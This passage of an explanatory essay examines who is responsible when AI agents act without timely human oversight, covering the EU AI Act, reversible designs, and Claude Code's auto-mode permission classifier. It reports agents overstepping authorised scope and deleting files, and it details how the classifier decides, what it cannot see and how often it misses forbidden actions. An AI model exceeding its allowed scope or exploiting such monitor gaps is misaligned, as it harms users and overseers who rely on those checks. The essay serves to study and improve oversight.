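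These rules don't apply yet. Under an amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, most of which are still unfinished. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. An agent that moves billing records would probably not count as high-risk.

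The requirement for a safe state is close to what the billing agent needed, but it applies when somebody presses the stop button. Article 14 contains no general rule for what the system should do if nobody presses it, and doesn't say how long a person must have to respond. A deployer could perhaps argue that a supervisor with a working stop button and 30 seconds' notice satisfies Article 14. The word "effectively" counts against that argument, but regulators and courts would have to decide how much.

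Article 14 does set a default for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so if nobody answers, the deployer must not act. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under the law.

The Act's introduction adds that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It also says that high-risk systems should help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but say little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision. They consider oversight a joint responsibility of developers, deployers and users, but find that nearly all of it currently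 falls on users.

### Deployers or supervisors

The main argument for holding deployers answerable is that they control the arrangement. The deployer set the billing run for 06:00, decided who would be on call and gave the agent no default. It could have checked its own records to see how long people take to answer messages at that hour. The supervisor could not change any of this at 05:45. Making the deployer pay for the wrong bills also gives it a reason to fix the arrangement, whereas disciplining the supervisor would still leave the next one with 15 minutes to respond.

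Regulators of automated driving are moving in a similar direction. New United Nations rules require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and to monitor their vehicles' performance on the road (UN News, 2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the automation is driving. That principle is hard to apply in the 10 seconds after a takeover request, when the car is still driving but the driver has a duty to respond.

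There is also a good case for holding supervisors accountable when they had a fair chance to respond. A supervisor who agreed to be on call, was awake and muted the agent's messages has let down the customers and colleagues who relied on them. If ignoring requests has no consequences, people will ignore more of them, and a company can't design a system that makes up for every careless employee. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the system's instructions. That is fair as long as the instructions were possible to follow. But a company could easily require supervisors to answer every request within five minutes, at any hour, and then blame whoever fails to.

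Deployers should therefore be responsible for giving supervisors a real chance to respond, and supervisors for how they use that chance. Compensation is separate, since the company can refund 200 customers without first deciding whether anyone was to blame.

Who is to blame in the billing case depends on what the supervisor was doing that night. If they were off duty and asleep, the company is at fault. The company is also at fault if they were on call but already dealing with eight other urgent requests, because it chose how many agents to give them. If they opened the message at 05:46, understood it and went back to bed, they deserve much of the blame, although the company still ran an agent with no safe default.

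Most companies may not keep good enough records to tell these cases apart. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity and the times of the notice and the response, which is a good start. But a name next to a missing response looks like negligence, whatever the reason. The log should also show when the supervisor opened the message, how many other requests they had at the time and how long their colleagues usually take to respond at that hour. If nine out of ten colleagues would have missed the same deadline, the supervisor had no realistic chance of meeting it.

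## Designs that need no urgent rescue

If a company arranges the work so that nobody needs to answer at 05:45, it doesn't have to ask who should have. It can limit what the agent can access, make its actions reversible or delay them, make the difficult decisions before work starts, or replace the human check with an automated one. Each design makes one of two premises of the dilemma false, without making supervisors more attentive or agents more competent: premise 3, that some cases need human action before a deadline, or premise 5, that nothing else prevents the harm.

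| Design | In the billing example | Premise it makes false | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | The agent can change a copy of the records but not the live ones | 3, because a mistake in the copy can wait | The job requires access to the live system |
| Reversible or delayed actions | The company can go back to the old database for a week | 3, for as long as going back still works | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
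| Human decisions taken before work starts | The supervisor decides in the evening that no mismatched record may go into a billing run | 5, because software applies the decision | A case comes up that the decision didn't cover |
| Automated checks in place of human ones | A program compares the databases and stops the billing run if they differ | 5, because the check prevents the harm | The check misses the problem |

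A limit is reliable only if something other than the agent enforces it. Summer Yue's limit on OpenClaw was a sentence in a conversation, and it was apparently lost when the software summarised that conversation. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes specifying an application's permitted behaviour before it runs and having separate software check the agents' actions against that specification, so safety doesn't depend on the agents restraining themselves. The specification also lists the points at which work must pause for a person.

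Companies already use simpler limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro forbid their agents outright from running the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set his agent's automated check not to approve messages to other people.

But limits also get in the way of work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file trouble. In 41 of them, the sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent's commands run, didn't suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tests while leaving the project's files exposed. When a command fails in the sandbox, the software often offers to run it outside, and after enough of these offers some users switch the sandbox off.

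### Level 4 cars and nuclear reactors

Level 4 driving removes the need for a rescue by making premise 5 false. The automation handles the fallback, so the car can reach a minimal risk condition even while the passenger sleeps. But the car must be able to do this everywhere it operates, which may limit where it can operate. The San Francisco blackout also showed that a stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for hundreds at once.

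Nuclear engineers go further and specify how long a plant must stay safe without human action. British practice has long followed a 30-minute rule, under which the safety case relies on automatic systems rather than operators for the first half-hour of an accident. Westinghouse's AP1000, a reactor design certified by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is meant to stay safe for 72 hours without operator action or power from the grid or diesel generators. Water flows down from tanks by gravity, and natural circulation and evaporation carry the heat away, but someone has to top up the water after three days.

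Half an hour gives control room staff time to work out what is happening, and is the upper end of the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves before taking over. Three days is long enough for help to arrive from elsewhere.

A company could set a similar period for its agents, based on how long a supervisor might plausibly be away. Someone who leaves at 18:00 on Friday and returns at 09:00 on Monday is gone for 63 hours, so a 72-hour period would cover an ordinary weekend. It would be too short if Monday were a public holiday, because the supervisor would then be gone for 87 hours.

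It is hard to prove that an agent would meet the target. Reactor engineers can work through a list of faults and calculate how the water and heat will behave in each, but nobody can list everything an agent with broad access might do. Showing that an agent can't harm the live system for 72 hours is much easier if the agent has no access to that system.

### The billing migration without the 06:00 deadline

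The billing agent faced a deadline only because the company had scheduled the 06:00 billing run to use the new database on the same morning. The company could instead have the agent copy the data into the new database and let the old system keep sending the bills until a person approves the change.

| Step | What happens | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The agent copies the records overnight | The old system sends the bills as usual |
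| Comparing | The agent finds the 200 mismatched records | The question waits |
| Trial run | Both databases produce the same day's bills, but only the old system sends them | The company stays on the old system |
| Switch-over | A person approves the change during working hours, after checking the results | The company stays on the old system |
| The week after | The old system keeps running and receives a copy of every new payment | The company keeps the old system for longer |

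At 05:45 the agent still can't tell which version of the 200 records is right. But the 06:00 run uses the old database, so the bills are no worse than they would have been without the migration. The supervisor can open the message at nine and spend the morning on it, so the 22 minutes they need no longer matter. Premise 3 is false for this problem because there is no longer a deadline.

The trial run also gives the supervisor better evidence than the agent's message did. If 50 of the 50,000 bills differ, most of the 200 mismatches don't affect what anybody pays this month, and the supervisor can start with those 50 bills.

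In exchange, the company has to pay for two systems, protect two copies of its customers' data, and wait days for a change that was supposed to take one night. It also has to copy new payments to the old system. Otherwise, at 1,000 payments a day, switching back after five days would lose 5,000 payments.

A common weakness of undoing an action is that it can also erase changes made since. In tests for *Can You Undo It?*, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved original. This erased the later edit every time. Merging the two sets of changes kept the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out. In another test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a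 check that only compared the two would have reported success.

Whether the extra week is worthwhile depends on what could go wrong. Suppose the week costs $5,000 and correcting a wrong bill costs $25. Correcting 200 bills would also cost $5,000, so the week would be worth its cost only if that error were certain. Correcting all 50,000 would cost $1.25 million, so avoiding even a 1 in 250 chance of that would justify the week.

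A few deadlines remain. Switching back to the old system can't recall a bill the new one has already sent, so the company might hold the first new bills for a day. If the old system's licence expires on the Friday, somebody has to find any remaining mistakes by then. But a supervisor who has lost track of the migration can catch up in a week, which they couldn't do in 15 minutes.

### Systems that let agents undo their work

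*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates a mistake's effects on the agent's own context from its effects on the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but only some changes to the outside world are reversible. The time and computing spent on the mistake are lost either way.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the context and the agent's working environment to a checkpoint. It also keeps information from the failed attempt, since an agent that forgot everything might repeat the mistake. *Cordon* (2026) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. The software holds back a group of changes until all of them succeed, and discards the whole group if any fail. Discarding them took a median of about 4 milliseconds in 15 trials. For this kind of mistake, undoing the changes takes almost no time, and the delay comes from noticing that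 something is wrong.

Other systems are designed to settle that without a person. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS, a system of agents for repairing cloud services, records its agents' actions. If a measure of severity shows that a repair has failed, a separate undo agent reverses those actions. This would suit the earlier live-network example, in which the on-call engineer had to decide quickly whether to reverse a change. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that whoever approves the action can inspect them first.

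*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports the most informative tests. It introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a tool meant to check code for errors also deleted files.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they looked like part of the job, including an installation script that had overwritten the project's settings. The original files were still safe in all 11 tasks, but in those three the user would have had to spot the problem before accepting the changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code,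 so an unexpected deletion was easier to see than in a real project.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. Fewer interruptions usually mean fewer checks, but YoloFS lets the user review the changes at the end, with no deadline.

Such tests are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other data over time, concludes that researchers often claim their systems can recover but rarely demonstrate it. It also warns that a system can restore its own records perfectly even when it has repeated an action in the outside world. If a billing agent crashes after charging a customer and its software restores a checkpoint from before the charge, the agent may charge the customer again.

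### What nobody can undo

*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. Somebody must have saved that state, the person or agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A sent message fails the last condition, as does a public post that people have read, because they still know what it said after it is deleted.

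A company can reduce some of this harm. It can't undo a password leak, but it can change the password. It can also delay an irreversible action, for instance by holding outgoing emails for an hour. The delay helps only if somebody checks the outbox before it ends, so if the supervisor is asleep, it has to last until morning. A delay that long would be fine for a newsletter but would make a warning about a burst pipe useless.

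In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss, and only 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report a serious loss than a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Most of the lost files were ordinary ones that a backup would have protected, but many of the users evidently had no recent backup.

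It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* labelled 536 tools that agents can use and rated 115 of them irreversible. When one author later reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels. In most of the other cases, the reviewer rated the tool as harder to undo. A designer who relies on such labels should test whether the undo works before an agent needs it.

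### Why 0.8% of actions can carry most of the harm

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated their share at 0.8%, but this figure is rough. Claude labelled the actions, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of them were real or part of a test. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where version control, which records every change to a project, makes many mistakes easy to reverse. The share would be much higher for an agent that answers customers' emails.

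Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 200 actions overnight has about an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible action, if such actions occur at random.

A small share of the actions can also account for most of the harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and gets 1% of each kind wrong. A reversible mistake costs $20 to fix and an irreversible one costs $5,000. The expected loss is about $198 from the 992 reversible actions and $400 from the other eight, so 0.8% of the actions cause two-thirds of the loss. Anthropic likewise warns that its reassuring averages can hide a few much riskier uses.

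The low figure still helps designers, because a supervisor could realistically read eight requests carefully, or the company could delay those eight actions until morning while the agent continued with the rest.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is probably the most widely used automated replacement for human approval. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that it has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

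As Anthropic described it at launch, auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely because this changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder because users can review the edits through version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows it.

The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and tool results because they may contain text from outsiders. As a result, the classifier lacks some facts. If an agent looks up a job number and cancels that job, the classifier can't tell where the number came from or whose job it was.

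It checks each action against more than 20 rules, which forbid things like mass deletion, switching off logs and changing live systems. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

To save time, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. It reasons through the case only if that first answer is to block. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous ones missed to the 17% mentioned earlier. Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier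 had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic has also made some decisions in advance. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Why 2.4% against 6.3% doesn't settle it

Anthropic found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately scored how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a score of 7 or above, with 7 being something like deleting rows from a live database. Manually approved sessions also had the higher rate at every other harm level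 that Anthropic tested.

Users picked their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and they seem to have kept manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

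The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode ones, serious harm would occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode could be slightly worse overall. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, which the trial with 1,053 testers also suggests, but they can't show how much safer it is.

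### When the user's request is vague

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers at two universities, tested auto mode on the kind of request that is hardest for it. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches. The requests ranged from naming the exact job to saying that some stale jobs "could use attention". Each request had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch, and similar items that belonged to other people were nearby.

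The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 142 changes that the answer key didn't allow. Auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 changes that were allowed. Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 changes were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Among the changes that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 30% to 33%.

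Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which the agent had overstepped by accident, while AmPermBench was designed to focus on requests whose limits are unclear. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but it does suggest that giving the agent a vague instruction and leaving it unsupervised is risky.

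*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tasks with much newer software. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, or 54%. This should be compared with the earlier 70%, because both figures count only actions that reached the classifier. But the sample is small, and the classifier was inconsistent. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. Two competing products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, missed 93% and 80% of their own agents' forbidden actions.

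The researchers then looked for the reason and found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Under the answer key, for instance, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the classifier. A careful person with the same information couldn't have known the rule either, though they might have asked.

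When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's classifier missed only 2 of the 24 actions and wrongly blocked 2% of permitted actions, down from 42%. Using a stronger model as the checker brought no comparable improvement. The sentence helped the agents even more than the classifier. When all three products reran the 128 tasks with it, no agent attempted a forbidden action, and Claude Code finished 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%.

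This is the strongest evidence here for taking human decisions before work starts. The person states the limits while they are still thinking about the job, and the software applies them hours later. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real supervisor will leave things out, and the study didn't test incomplete limits.

It is compatible with Yan's experiment, in which people who had set their own rules approved more overreach. The added sentence settled the question, whereas those people had mostly chosen "ask", a rule that only produces another prompt and so still relies on the supervisor's attention at that moment.

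### When the prompts come back

Manual approval returns after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

Three blocks in a row will rarely be a coincidence. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, all three actions in a set of three would be blocked about once in 16 million sets. In practice, false alarms cluster, because an agent that has had one action blocked tends to try something similar. Either way, the agent is stuck on something unusual. Twenty blocks in a session may be much weaker evidence of a problem, because at the same 0.4% rate, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty after about 5,000 actions.

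So the user is called back when the job has become difficult, after a long time with no reason to follow it. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Nuro, one agent ran from 10 pm until 5 am. If it had called an engineer at 4 am, the engineer would have had six hours of work to catch up on, and would then have had to approve each action separately.

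This makes premises 1 and 4 true again, but it doesn't necessarily bring back the whole dilemma. If the agent is working on a copy of the data, a prompt can usually wait until morning, so premise 3 is still false. The engineer's main risk is then approving something they don't understand. But if the agent has already rerouted half of a live network, waiting does harm, and the engineer is like a Level 3 driver looking up from a film.

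When Claude Code runs with no user to ask, it ends the process. This is also harmless when the agent is working on a copy, but it could do harm halfway through a change to a live system. An automated check therefore works best together with one of the other designs. The software could stop the agent, return its files to the last checkpoint and ask the engineer one question about how to proceed. The engineer then wouldn't have to approve a series of technical steps at 4 am.

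Governments and AI companies increasingly recommend matching human oversight to how risky and reversible an action is, much as the AWS tiers do. For example, an agent can edit a draft freely but needs a person's consent to make a payment. This reserves people's limited attention for actions where a mistake would be hard to undo.

Some of the same guidance also allows a company to relax its approvals once an agent has proved reliable. That is sensible for reversible actions, but a good general record is weak evidence about irreversible ones. At Anthropic's rate, only about eight of an agent's 1,000 successful actions would be irreversible. An agent that gets three in ten such actions wrong on average would still have a 6% chance of getting all eight right. Such a record might justify letting the agent edit files without approval, but the company would need to see it make many more correct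 payments before it stopped checking them.
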